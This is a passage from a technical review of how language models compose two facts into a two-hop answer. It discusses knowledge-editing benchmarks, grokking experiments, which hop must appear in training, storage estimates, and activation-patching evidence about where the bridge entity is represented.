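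OLMo learned the training sentences in all three orders, but it generalised to the new people much better when the facts came first or were mixed with the implications. Starting with the implications still helped a little, so reading consequences of known facts can't be the only way a model learns to use them. Feng and colleagues don't know what the other mechanism is.

They also tried to move the learned ability from one model to another. They trained one copy of OLMo on the facts F and then on their implications, and a second copy on counterfactual facts F′, in which the same people had other cities. They then added to the second copy the weight changes that the first had made while learning the implications:

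W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,implications − W_F)

If those changes contained only memorised animals, the second copy should give each person's original animal, but if they contained a way to get from a city to its animal, it should give the new city's animal. Adding the changes improved the average rank of the new city's animal from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used changes from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, the rank was 8.38. But the first copy's changes also improved the rank of the original animals, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the first copy had partly memorised them.

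Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same effects more weakly, and their grafts moved more of the memorised answers. They also did worse with a new second hop than with a new first hop. Even OLMo was sensitive to the learning rate. At about three times the rate used in the main experiments, it still learned the single facts but was much worse at composing them. A failure to compose at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't compose facts.

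### When the new word is the answer

Knowledge editing replaces a fact that a model already holds, which gives another way to vary which hop is new. Two common tests check whether the model's answers to related questions change accordingly. MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) uses multi-hop questions that depend on edited facts, while RippleEdits (Cohen et al., 2024) covers the wider consequences of an edit and includes two-hop questions.

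Both include two kinds of question, which differ in whether the edit contains the answer. One edit in MQuAKE changes gelato's country of origin to Portugal. The correct completion of "The capital of the country where gelato originated is" then becomes "Lisbon", which the edit never mentions. Portugal is only the intermediate step. If the edit had instead made Porto the capital of Italy, the correct completion would be "Porto", the word the model was just trained to produce. The model could give that answer by repeating the new word, without connecting gelato to Italy.

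*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports separate scores for questions where the new word is the answer and questions where it is only the bridge. In its test with Qwen 2.5 7B, the new word was the answer to 241 of the 300 two-hop questions in MQuAKE. After plain fine-tuning, three models got 81% to 89% of questions right when the new word was the answer, but each got only 30% right when it was the bridge. The results on RippleEdits were similar, at 76% to 80% and 26% to 30%, although at most 40 questions per model had the new word as the answer.

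An average over all the questions hides this. If a model gets 81% of the 241 easier questions right and 30% of the other 59, its overall score is 71%, which is what the paper reports for fine-tuned Qwen. If only 59 questions were easier and 241 were harder, the same accuracies would give an overall score of 40%.

Mixing them can also reverse a comparison between methods:

| Editing method, on Qwen 2.5 7B | All two-hop questions | New word is only the bridge |
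|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71% | 30% |
| CaKE | 75% | 27% |
| AlphaEdit | 19% | 53% |

CaKE adds practice questions written by another language model. It has the highest overall score here but does no better than plain fine-tuning on questions where the new word is only the bridge. AlphaEdit does best on those bridge questions, though its overall score is by far the lowest. The bridge questions come from a larger set of 213.

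The errors suggest that fine-tuned models tend to repeat the new word. After an edit that placed the origin of a band called the Fireballs in England, the fine-tuned Qwen model named the country's head of state as "England". Depending on the model, 25% to 56% of the errors on bridge questions after fine-tuning or CaKE repeated the new word in this way. After fine-tuning on one edit, the models also lost 58% to 74% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship. High scores on questions that end in the new word are therefore poor evidence of composition through a new second hop. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem because all 20 possible mayors were names from the fine-tuning data, so a general preference for new names couldn't favour the right one.

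Even the 30% may be too high, because an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in a short output, and the model gets two chances at each question, once as an unfinished sentence and once as an ordinary question. Under a stricter rule that also rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer, fine-tuned models scored only 11% to 21%. Before editing, the same models composed 51% to 54% of the original facts under the lenient rule and 30% to 37% under the strict one. Under both rules, the models composed facts much less often when the first hop was fine-tuned rather than pretrained.

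### A method that works for only one hop

AlphaEdit shows how much the position of the new fact can matter. It changes MLP weights in early layers, where the model processes the subject of the fact, and limits the changes to directions that should leave other knowledge intact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* split its results on MQuAKE by which fact had changed:

| Edited fact | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
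|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second hop only | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Both hops | 10% | 2% | 2% |

The first row is based on only 59 questions for Qwen 2.5 and 23 for Llama. On the larger set of 213 questions with an edited first hop, the scores were 53%, 46% and 48%. The same models composed the original facts about as often, so a fact doesn't have to come from pretraining to work well as a first hop.

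AlphaEdit ties the new fact to the subject's name in the prompt. If the edit changes gelato's country to Portugal, the model can retrieve Portugal because gelato appears in the question. If the edit changes Italy's capital instead, the model must first identify Italy as the bridge, since the question mentions only gelato. By then it has probably passed the early layers that AlphaEdit changed. This fits the results for OLMo, where a new fact in the last eight layers could not serve as the first hop, and a new fact in the first 24 layers mostly failed as the second hop.

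A model can compose facts when the second hop is new, as OLMo did after ordinary fine-tuning. But this was the harder case for all four models that Feng and colleagues tested, and it is harder to measure fairly because the answer is itself a new word.

### Which pretrained facts support new learning?

The fact from pretraining can vary too. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can build on when it learns something new, from inert facts, which it can only recall.

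In one experiment, researchers took relations that models already know, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer a random label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on sentences about a fictional book in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The sentences never mentioned continents or the rule. Finally, they asked the model for the emblem of a place missing from the training data, such as Munich. The model can answer "crab" only if it uses its existing knowledge that Munich is in Europe.

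The researchers measured three things for each relation:

- **Recall** is how often the original model picks the right answer for the known relation, such as Europe for Paris.
- **Pre-linearity** is how accurately a simple linear classifier can read that answer from the original model's hidden states, beyond what it would score by always choosing the most common answer.
- **Generalization** is how often the fine-tuned model gives the right label for subjects missing from the training data.

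The classifier takes the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, reduces it to a vector z of 16 numbers, and predicts softmax(Wz + b), where W and b are learned. To measure pre-linearity, Mehri and Schütze scored the classifier only on subjects absent from its training data.

Across 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, pre-linearity predicted generalization better than recall did. Within each model, pre-linearity's correlation with generalization was between 0.87 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. Controlling for pre-linearity lowered recall's correlation to between 0.40 and 0.58. Controlling for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in a pretraining corpus lowered pre-linearity's correlation only to between 0.70 and 0.82.

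This may help to explain why Llama 3 8B recalled about 65% of the second hops in the semi-synthetic test but answered only 20% of the two-hop questions. Some facts about Scala may be easier to use than others, even if the model can state them all. The evidence is indirect, though, because Mehri and Schütze read the hidden state of a subject that the prompt names, whereas a two-hop question doesn't name Scala. Their models could also have linked the label directly to features that European places share, without passing through "Europe" to reach "crab". Mehri and Schütze distinguish this kind of generalization from two-hop questions, whose answers follow necessarily from the facts.

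The correlation also doesn't prove that linear readability causes generalization, because the two could rise together if fine-tuning and the classifier learn in similar ways from the same hidden states. The models' mistakes fit that explanation. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the classifier's top three answers for Munich. After splitting credit among the possible explanations, they attributed 21.5% of errors to the classifier's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the errors among subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for only 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

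## What must a model see in training before facts compose?

Small models trained from scratch must see the fact needed for the second hop used that way in some two-hop training example, in addition to seeing both facts stated. Otherwise, a model that knows Hay was born in Showing can fail to use this fact when a question identifies Hay only through Russ. Researchers can establish this only because they write all of the training text themselves, which rules out the hidden documents that complicate every result on Llama 3 or GPT-4o.

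### From BERT to grokking

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT on invented facts. BERT is an early transformer that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. It learned some one-step rules well. For example, when certain relations always held in both directions, it completed 98.4% of new cases correctly. To test composition, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT on pairs of facts and most of the conclusions that followed from them. BERT correctly completed 99.98% of the facts in its training text but only 0.01% of the conclusions they had left out, and longer training didn't help.

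They then sorted the entities into groups of ten whose members shared the same relations, just as all planes are faster than all cars and all cars faster than all bikes. Precision on new conclusions now peaked at 76%. Kassner and colleagues concluded that models can learn to compose facts that are part of a rich structure. But BERT could also have copied the answer from another member of the same group without using the bridge entity.

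The groups also changed how many conclusions each second hop contributed to, which only later work showed to be important. In the first version, each conclusion came from three entities drawn at random, so the second hop of a test question had almost never contributed to any other conclusion. In the grouped version, each second hop contributed to ten conclusions, most of which were in the training text.

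Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied composition in a transformer of the GPT-2 type, with eight layers. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random facts, which makes 40,000 single facts. The model trained on all of these, and also on two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The key quantity was the ratio

φ = (two-hop facts in training) / (single facts available to build them)

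With φ at 7.2, the model had learned over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. Training for roughly 50 times as long brought its accuracy close to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. A higher φ shortened the delay, and with φ at 18 the model reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting the data. Adding entities at a fixed φ made no real difference.

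Wang and colleagues explain the effect by how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that composes needs only the single facts and a second copy of those used as second hops, fewer than 80,000 items in total. Training also penalised large weights, which favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made the model generalise sooner.

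The same count shows why the "Spouses" data put little pressure on Llama 3 8B to compose. The training set included direct two-hop answers for 450 couples. The model could memorise those 450 answers or store a second copy of 450 birthplaces. Composition would not reduce what the model has to store, because each birthplace is the second hop of only one question. The ratio for these couples is 0.5, far below 7.2, which supports the concern of Balesni and colleagues that their data gave the models too little pressure to compose.

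Even a high ratio did not let the model combine every fact. Wang and colleagues had kept 5% of the single facts out of all two-hop examples. The model learned these facts, but it could not combine two of them even after 2 million training steps. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace are like these held-out facts, because the training documents state them only as single facts.

### Which of the two facts must be familiar?

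That test can't tell us which hop caused the failure, because both facts were missing from the two-hop examples. Two later studies separated the hops. A fact counts as familiar if the researchers allowed it to appear inside two-hop training examples, and as unfamiliar if training stated it only on its own. The two hops then give four kinds of test question. Zhang and colleagues, the team that trained a small transformer on arbitrary symbols, obtained these results after 3.5 million steps:

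| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | about 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | over 80% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | near zero |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | near zero |

The model knew all the individual facts, so poor recall doesn't explain its failures. An unfamiliar first hop did little harm, but the model could almost never answer the question when the second hop was unfamiliar.

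In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern with almost the same data. Their model first memorised the training data, then learned to answer new questions that combined two familiar facts, and much later learned to handle an unfamiliar first hop. It did not learn to handle an unfamiliar second hop.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether a fact must appear as the second hop of a two-hop training example or whether either hop is enough. For some facts, they removed every training example that used them as a second hop. These facts still appeared on their own and as first hops, but the model failed questions that needed them as second hops. Its other answers were unaffected. Among facts that did appear as second hops, the model learned to use the more frequent ones earlier in training.

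A model trained only on two-hop examples, without single statements such as "Hay was born in Showing", still learned to answer new questions built from familiar facts. Adding the single statements only made it learn this sooner.

The first hop is easier partly because of the format of the data. With names in place of the symbols, a single fact is "Russ, spouse, Hay" and a two-hop fact is "Russ, spouse, birthplace, Showing". Both begin with the same two tokens, and a model of this kind processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so its hidden state at "spouse" is identical in both. When the model learns to predict "Hay" from that state, it also prepares the state from which the second hop will start.

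The second hop lacks this advantage. In the single fact about Hay's birthplace, "Hay" enters the model as a word at the first layer. In the two-hop question, Hay is represented only by a hidden state partway through the layers, and the layers above that point don't store Hay's birthplace.

Even the success with unfamiliar first hops depended on the rest of the training data. It appeared when 80% of the single facts were familiar, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the single statements of the familiar facts. They think unfamiliar facts come to produce the right hidden state because many familiar facts lead to the same entity and pull the states together. They call this success illusory, which seems too harsh because the model does retrieve the correct bridge and use it. But they are right that the success depends on how the data are written. In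 ordinary English, a fact and a question that relies on it may begin with different words, as in "Russ is married to Hay" and "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

### Does the model have to store a fact twice?

A transformer needs two copies of a fact if the fact must be available in lower layers for direct questions and in upper layers for second hops. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they compared snapshots of their model during training. The bridge entity was readable in a middle layer from early on, but replacing that hidden state hardly affected the answer until the model began to generalise. The upper layers had apparently learned the second-hop facts in the meantime. Training did not push them to learn facts that never served as second hops.

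A second task, in which Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, supports this account. The model succeeded with facts that it had seen only on their own in training. It can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The difficulty therefore arises when one lookup has to wait for the result of another, not whenever two facts must be combined.

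Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy without examining hidden states. Earlier research found that a transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If a model stores each fact twice, it should need about twice as many parameters to learn the same facts.

They invented profiles of between 1,000 and 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, such as a boss or a best friend, and four other properties, such as a birth city. The number of bits a model must store depends on how it answers two-hop questions:

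- **Each fact once:** N log₂ N₀ + N Σ log₂ Vₐ
- **Each fact twice:** N log₂ N₀ + 2N Σ log₂ Vₐ
- **Every two-hop answer separately:** N log₂ N₀ + R N Σ log₂ Vₐ

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, R the number of relations, and Vₐ the number of possible values of attribute a. The sum runs over all 21 attributes.

With 10,000 people, naming one person takes about 13.3 bits, so storing each person's 17 relations takes about 226 bits. If we ignore the names and the four properties, a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 1.1 million parameters to store each fact once, 2.3 million to store it twice, and 19 million to memorise every two-hop answer.

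Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and used the remaining loss to estimate how much information each had stored. For direct answers, the estimates came closest to 2 bits per parameter when they assumed that models store each fact twice. When the models used a chain of thought, the results suggested that they stored each fact only once. This makes sense, because writing down the bridge lets the model reuse the same lower layers for the second lookup.

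The evidence is only suggestive. Calculating the stored information from two-hop answers requires assuming how the model stores the facts, which is the question being studied. On single-fact questions, where no such assumption is needed, the models in this study reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter. Classifiers that Johnston and colleagues trained to read the bridge from the hidden states also did no better on models that seemed to compose than on models that seemed to memorise. Still, the storage estimates agree with what Wang and colleagues found by a completely different method.

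In one variation with four relations instead of 17, some small models memorised the two-hop answers separately, barely learned the single facts and failed on every new question. Two-hop questions still outnumbered single-fact questions by ten to one in training, so many two-hop examples don't guarantee that a model will compose facts. But with fewer relations, each single fact can be the second hop of fewer different two-hop facts. The ratio φ was therefore at most about 4 rather than 17, and the failure fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

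A result from Johnston and colleagues conflicts with the four-way test. They withheld seven different components from the two-hop examples, such as a particular person, a relation, or a first-hop fact. Without chain of thought, their models could answer new questions only if every component, including the first hop, had already appeared in the same position during training.

The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In this study, a single-fact question read "What was Bob's mother?" and the model was trained to predict only the answer, so it could look up the mother as late as the question mark. "What was Bob's mother's boss?" has no question mark after "mother", so the model may not retrieve the mother in time to look up her boss. In the symbolic data, by contrast, the model had to predict the bridge right at the relation. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the models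 also differed in size. The studies agree about the second hop, so that requirement is much better established than the exception for the first.

### A test with 100,000 invented people

These studies used either bare symbols or questions from a fixed template. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) moved closer to ordinary text by writing short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, a birth city, a university, a main subject, an employer, a work city, one friend and one enemy.

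Karmim and colleagues divided these people into two groups of 50,000, with all friendships and enmities between members of the same group. Pretraining included biographies of both groups, but only the exposed group also had texts that connected two facts. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch, then fine-tuned it on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested it on the other 25% and on the held-out group.

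With biographies alone, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised accuracy for exposed people to just 8%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of extra pretraining text. Some were English sentences, and others were triples, which give the same information as a bare list of labelled items. Some named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." Others left it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The two-hop scores were:

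| Extra text about exposed people | Exposed, tested | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Triples without the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Triples with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 1% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% |
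| All of the above | 71% | 1% |

A Llama-style model of the same size gave similar results. The extra text displaced some of the biographies, so recall of single facts about held-out people fell, in one case to 37%. Lower recall didn't cause the failure, because the model never combined two facts about a held-out person even when it could recall each one separately.

Held-out people were unfamiliar in both positions, so the experiment repeats the hardest of the four cases in English. It doesn't test whether the model could combine an unfamiliar first hop with a familiar second one, because no question led from a held-out person to an exposed one.

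The high scores for exposed people may not be evidence of composition. Karmim and colleagues kept the tested people out of fine-tuning, but not out of the extra pretraining text. That text included "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which already contains the answer to the two-hop question about Marcus. The model may have memorised this sentence and learned from fine-tuning how to answer questions about it, without needing to know who his friend was.

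Other results also suggest that the model hadn't learned a general way to chain facts. In the best condition, it answered 76% of the two-hop questions but named a person's friend correctly only 60% of the time. When it knew both single facts, it answered only 60% of the two-hop questions, whereas a model that composes facts should do better on these questions than it does overall. These comparisons are rough, because the paper also reports 99% accuracy on single facts in the same condition, so its tables can't all use the same measure. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1% to 2% throughout.

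Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to composed facts in pretraining is necessary for latent composition. They also suspect that GPT-2 learned associations about particular people from the extra text rather than a reusable method, and this suspicion fits their results better than their conclusion does. If the extra text gave the answers themselves, the experiment shows only that GPT-2 couldn't answer without seeing the answers in training, not that the exposure made it compose.

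### Why did naming the bridge not help?

The 2% for sentences that name the bridge is puzzling. A sentence like "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" states both facts in order. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose above zero when it learned about Russ and Hay from documents of this kind, but GPT-2 was trained on far more of them and did not improve.

The biggest difference in the training text is that GPT-2's also included five versions of Delia's own biography, each of which could give her birthplace. For Llama, the shared document was the only source of Hay's birthplace. This matters if shared documents work by linking the first person's name directly to the answer. Once a model can predict Ashford from Delia alone, linking Ashford to Marcus as well would do little to improve its predictions.

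In the toy model, where each name adds a fixed weight to a city's score, Russ's weight grows more slowly as the prediction improves. If the model also reads an equal number of documents that connect only Hay with Showing, Hay's weight grows from both kinds of document, while Russ's grows only from the shared ones. By the time the model gives Showing a probability of 99% in the shared document, it gives Showing about 5% from Russ alone, compared with 39% when it trained only on shared documents.

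A link this weak could be enough for Russ, because no other city is connected with him. But Marcus is connected with several, since his biography gives his own birthplace and other texts give his enemy's. These links would easily outweigh a faint one to Ashford. Sentences without the bridge avoid this problem, because the model can predict Ashford only from "Marcus Halloway's friend."

The two models also differed greatly in prior training. Llama 3 8B had already learned from an enormous amount of text how marriages, birthplaces and possessives work, and it can compose some real facts. GPT-2 had been trained only on the invented people. A shared document may help by letting a model apply an existing ability to new facts, but GPT-2 had no such ability to apply.

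Fine-tuning may have been a further obstacle. Karmim and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The model pretrained on sentences with the bridge scored only 2% even on the two-hop questions it was fine-tuned on, so its failure on new questions is less informative. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the model pretrained only on biographies, two-hop accuracy for exposed people rose to 99%, but recall of single facts about held-out people fell to 1%.

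The tests also differed. GPT-2 had to produce the whole answer exactly, whether it was a city or a full date. Llama had worked examples and a restricted list of cities to choose from. Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is more sensitive than accuracy. Karmim and colleagues report only accuracy, so they could have missed a weak effect. The scoring alone probably can't explain a score as low as 2%, but it may exaggerate the contrast.

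Delia's separate biographies seem the most promising explanation, and it would be easy to test by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the shared documents about Russ and Hay together with separate documents that give Hay's birthplace. If the model's two-hop accuracy fell back to zero, the separate documents would be the cause, which would strengthen the case for a direct association between Russ and Showing. If accuracy did not drop, the difference would more likely come from what Llama learned in pretraining.

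### How far do small models speak for large ones?

Some results on large models match the rule about the second hop. Llama 3 8B could sometimes connect Nadia, an invented person, to the release year of her favourite language, Scala. The first hop, from Nadia to Scala, was unfamiliar, but pretraining text must often have mentioned Scala indirectly, so the second hop, from Scala to its release year, could well have been familiar. Similarly, the editing method AlphaEdit worked for new first hops but failed for new second hops.

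The small symbolic models failed almost completely when the second hop was unfamiliar, but OLMo 7B did not. It ranked John Doe far above chance as the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple, although no training example had used this invented fact as a second hop. The ranking test was easy, but the result shows that pretrained models don't always need to have seen a fact used as a second hop.

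The storage account is compatible with the exception. Nothing in training leads a small model trained from scratch to store an unfamiliar fact in its upper layers. But fine-tuning a pretrained model changes the upper layers too, and OLMo did better with a new second hop when only its last eight layers could change. On this view, the model needs a copy of the fact in the right layers, and two-hop examples may be only one way to create it.

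There is little direct evidence about the effect of model size. Ye and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. It went through the same three stages, but its accuracy with unfamiliar first hops fluctuated widely. Karmim and colleagues tested GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters, and all of them scored 1% on two-hop questions about held-out people, but this test used only biographies, without the nine kinds of extra text. They argue that more parameters can't supply a missing training signal. That is reasonable, but they assume the signal must be composed facts about the same people. A model with broad pretraining might learn to compose facts from examples about some people and then do the same for others.

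Real text also differs from these corpora in ways that could help models compose facts. Ye and colleagues argue that pretraining text probably contains more connected facts than isolated ones, which would make most well-known facts familiar in their sense. They don't measure this, and they call their findings preliminary guidance about large models. Real entities also fall into groups that share many relations, like the groups that raised BERT's score.

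The largest gap in the research concerns long documents. A real biography might name Marcus's friend in one paragraph and describe her childhood in Ashford two pages later, calling her "she" or "his friend". Such a text never states the composed fact in a single sentence, but predicting "Ashford" may still require the model to keep track of who "his friend" is. Karmim and colleagues say that their synthetic setting can't show whether related facts that occur together naturally in long texts could replace explicit two-hop examples. To find out, researchers would need to train a model on long, varied documents while controlling which facts appear together and in which position.

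## What is different inside the model about a fact learned by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on a new fact teaches a model to produce the right word, but often not the hidden state that the second hop depends on. This is the best-supported difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts, though it seems to be one of degree, because pretrained facts have a milder form of the same fault. Most of the evidence comes from questions whose bridge entity the model already knew, such as a country. It is less clear what goes wrong when the bridge entity is also new, as Hay is, and models fail almost completely on those questions.

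### The bridge as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because the bridge entity is an output in one document and an input in the other. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" adjusts the final hidden state so that unembedding gives "Hay" a high score. In "Hay was born in Showing", "Hay" enters at the first layer, and the model learns to retrieve Showing from the representations that the next layers compute from it. Neither document trains the model to retrieve Showing from the state that produces "Hay", but the model must do this to answer directly where Russ's spouse was born.

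The hypothesis fits the success of chain of thought, which turns the output "Hay" back into an input. It is also plausible because most language models use one set of vectors to represent words at the input and a separate set to score words at the output (Wang and Sun, 2025, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*). A state that suits one purpose may therefore suit the other poorly.

Balesni and colleagues present this as speculation and did not measure it. Their results also count against a strict version of it. In the semi-synthetic test, too, fine-tuning teaches the model Nadia's favourite language as an output, but Llama 3 8B still answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If an output state could never serve as an input, the model should have done no better than guessing.

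### What the second hop receives

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports measurements relevant to this hypothesis. The measurements concern knowledge edits, such as one that changes gelato's origin from Italy to Portugal. The paper is a preprint by a single author, Zhiyun Shi, so the results still need independent replication.

Shi began with unedited models and patched in the bridge one layer at a time to see where the second hop takes it in. For a question about the capital of gelato's country of origin, the patch would be the model's state for "Italy" in the sentence "This is about Italy". The scores on questions outside the main test were:

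| Model | Description only | Name's state patched in (best layer) | Name written in the prompt | Layers where patching helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

Patching in a name's state helped less and less in later layers. In Qwen 2.5, which has 28 layers, the bridge apparently has to be present by about layer 10. The benefit in the lowest layers is unsurprising, because patching there is almost the same as writing the name in the prompt.

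To find the layer where the second hop stops using the bridge, Shi took questions that the unedited models answered correctly and blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge from a chosen layer upwards. In Qwen 2.5, blocking attention from layer 24 upwards left nearly all the answers intact. Across the three models, blocking it from an early layer removed 40% to 48% of the correct answers. The models must have reached the remaining answers in some other way, perhaps through other words in the description or through a shortcut.

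Shi then edited the models and measured how far the bridge's hidden state was from the new entity:

d = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at the bridge in the two-hop question, and e is the unedited model's state for the new entity in a neutral sentence. A distance of 0 means the two states are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen 2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, when the bridge still referred to the old country. It was 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, the method that adds practice questions. The edited models could state the new fact, but their state at the bridge was slightly further from the new country's state than before the edit.

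Part of this increase may be unrelated to the fact itself, because fine-tuning slightly shifts many of a model's hidden states and e comes from the model before fine-tuning. Another comparison found some movement toward the new entity. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in 38% after plain fine-tuning, though the old entity was still closer in most cases.

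The strongest evidence comes from repairing the bridge. On 213 questions that need the new entity only as a bridge, Shi replaced the bridge's hidden state in the edited models with the unedited model's state for the new entity. In Qwen 2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the training method. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The same patch also helped unedited models:

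| Model | Edited model, patched | Unedited model, its own facts | Unedited model, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54–55% | 51% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35–45% | 43% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45–51% | 45% | 58% |

Fine-tuning seems to do some harm to the second hop as well as the bridge. Shi concludes that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The patch gives the edited and unedited models the same state for the bridge entity, so they should do equally well if the second hop is intact. The edited models did worse in every case, by 13 or 14 percentage points in Qwen 2.5, though the bridge explains more of the loss in that model.

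In another test, Shi trained the bridge's hidden state to resemble a chosen target. Accuracy was lower than with plain fine-tuning when the target was either the vector that scores the entity's name at the output or the vector with which the name enters the first layer. Accuracy was much higher, at 67% in Qwen 2.5, when the target was a state from a prompt in which the model had read the name and was about to repeat it. That state makes the model say the name at least 99% of the time, so a state can be ready for output and still support a second lookup. The second hop seems to need the information that a model builds up over several layers after reading a name.

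### Information in the wrong layers

Shi's edits changed the first hop and relied on pretraining for the second. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on both facts, as in the "Spouses" experiment. They took the facts from biomedical and academic databases and checked that the models could answer only about 4% to 6% of the single-fact questions before fine-tuning. For example, one fact is that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo, and another is that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The two-hop question is which drug targets the genes or proteins that are active in the embryo.

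The researchers describe the failure as a gap between knowing and using, with two measures:

accuracy gap = A_mem − A_gen

lag = T_gen − T_mem

A_mem and A_gen are the final accuracies on single facts and on two-hop questions. T_mem is the number of passes through the training data the model needs to recall the facts, and T_gen is the number it needs to start answering the two-hop question correctly ten times in a row.

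In one set of runs, each model learned only the facts for a single question. With LoRA, the models needed about 10 or 11 passes to recall the facts. The runs that reached a stable two-hop answer took 15 to 17 passes on average, but the models ended up answering only 30% to 33% of the questions correctly. Training all the weights instead raised this to about 60% for two Qwen models and left two Llama models at about 30%.

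These scores are far above the zero for the "Spouses" questions, but they are weak evidence of composition, because a model fine-tuned on one gene and one drug can answer a question that asks for a drug by repeating the one it just learned. When the researchers taught 1,000 facts at once, two-hop accuracy fell to between 5% and 18%, while recall of single facts stayed at 97% or higher.

Dai and colleagues then asked whether the missing information was present elsewhere in the network. They used a method they call self-patching, in which they copied the hidden state of the first entity, here "embryo", from one layer into another and let the model continue from there. They tried every pair of layers at many points in training. "Embryo" is the last word of the gene's description, so they intervened roughly where Shi looked for the bridge.

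The information needed to answer the two-hop question was often present before the model could use it. Among runs that eventually learned to answer the question, patching at least one pair of layers already gave the right answer in 73% of the Llama 3.1 8B runs and 63% of the Qwen 2.5 7B runs when the model could first recall both facts. Without patching, the models answered correctly in 12% and 5%. More pairs worked as training continued, until the model no longer needed the patch. The number of working pairs also grew in failed runs, but the model never learned to answer without patching. Dai and colleagues think that training stalls because the loss on the single facts is by then close to zero, so little is left to drive further learning.

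In models fine-tuned on 1,000 biomedical facts, self-patching raised two-hop accuracy from 12% to 50% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 18% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are upper limits, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and Qwen's 28 layers make 784 pairs. As a control, the researchers copied in a state from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen's accuracy only to 19%. But they always put that state into the layer it came from, so the control had 28 chances per question instead of 784.

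A test of different positions is more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen recalled the facts but never learned to answer the two-hop question, patching the first entity recovered 64% of the answers, while patching a random token recovered 14%. The information therefore seems to be located mainly at the entity.

The most effective patches took states from early or late layers and put them into the middle layers. The benefit from late states is easy to understand, since Biran and colleagues had also found that copying later states back into earlier layers helped. The benefit from early states is harder to explain, because moving them up skips layers that would normally add information. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact in layers that don't line up with the middle layers that combine facts. Their experiments don't show why those middle layers fail to receive the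 information.

### What the upper layers learn

Even a model that identifies the bridge entity perfectly can't use it if later layers can't look up the second fact. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their eight-layer transformer, which failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only on its own.

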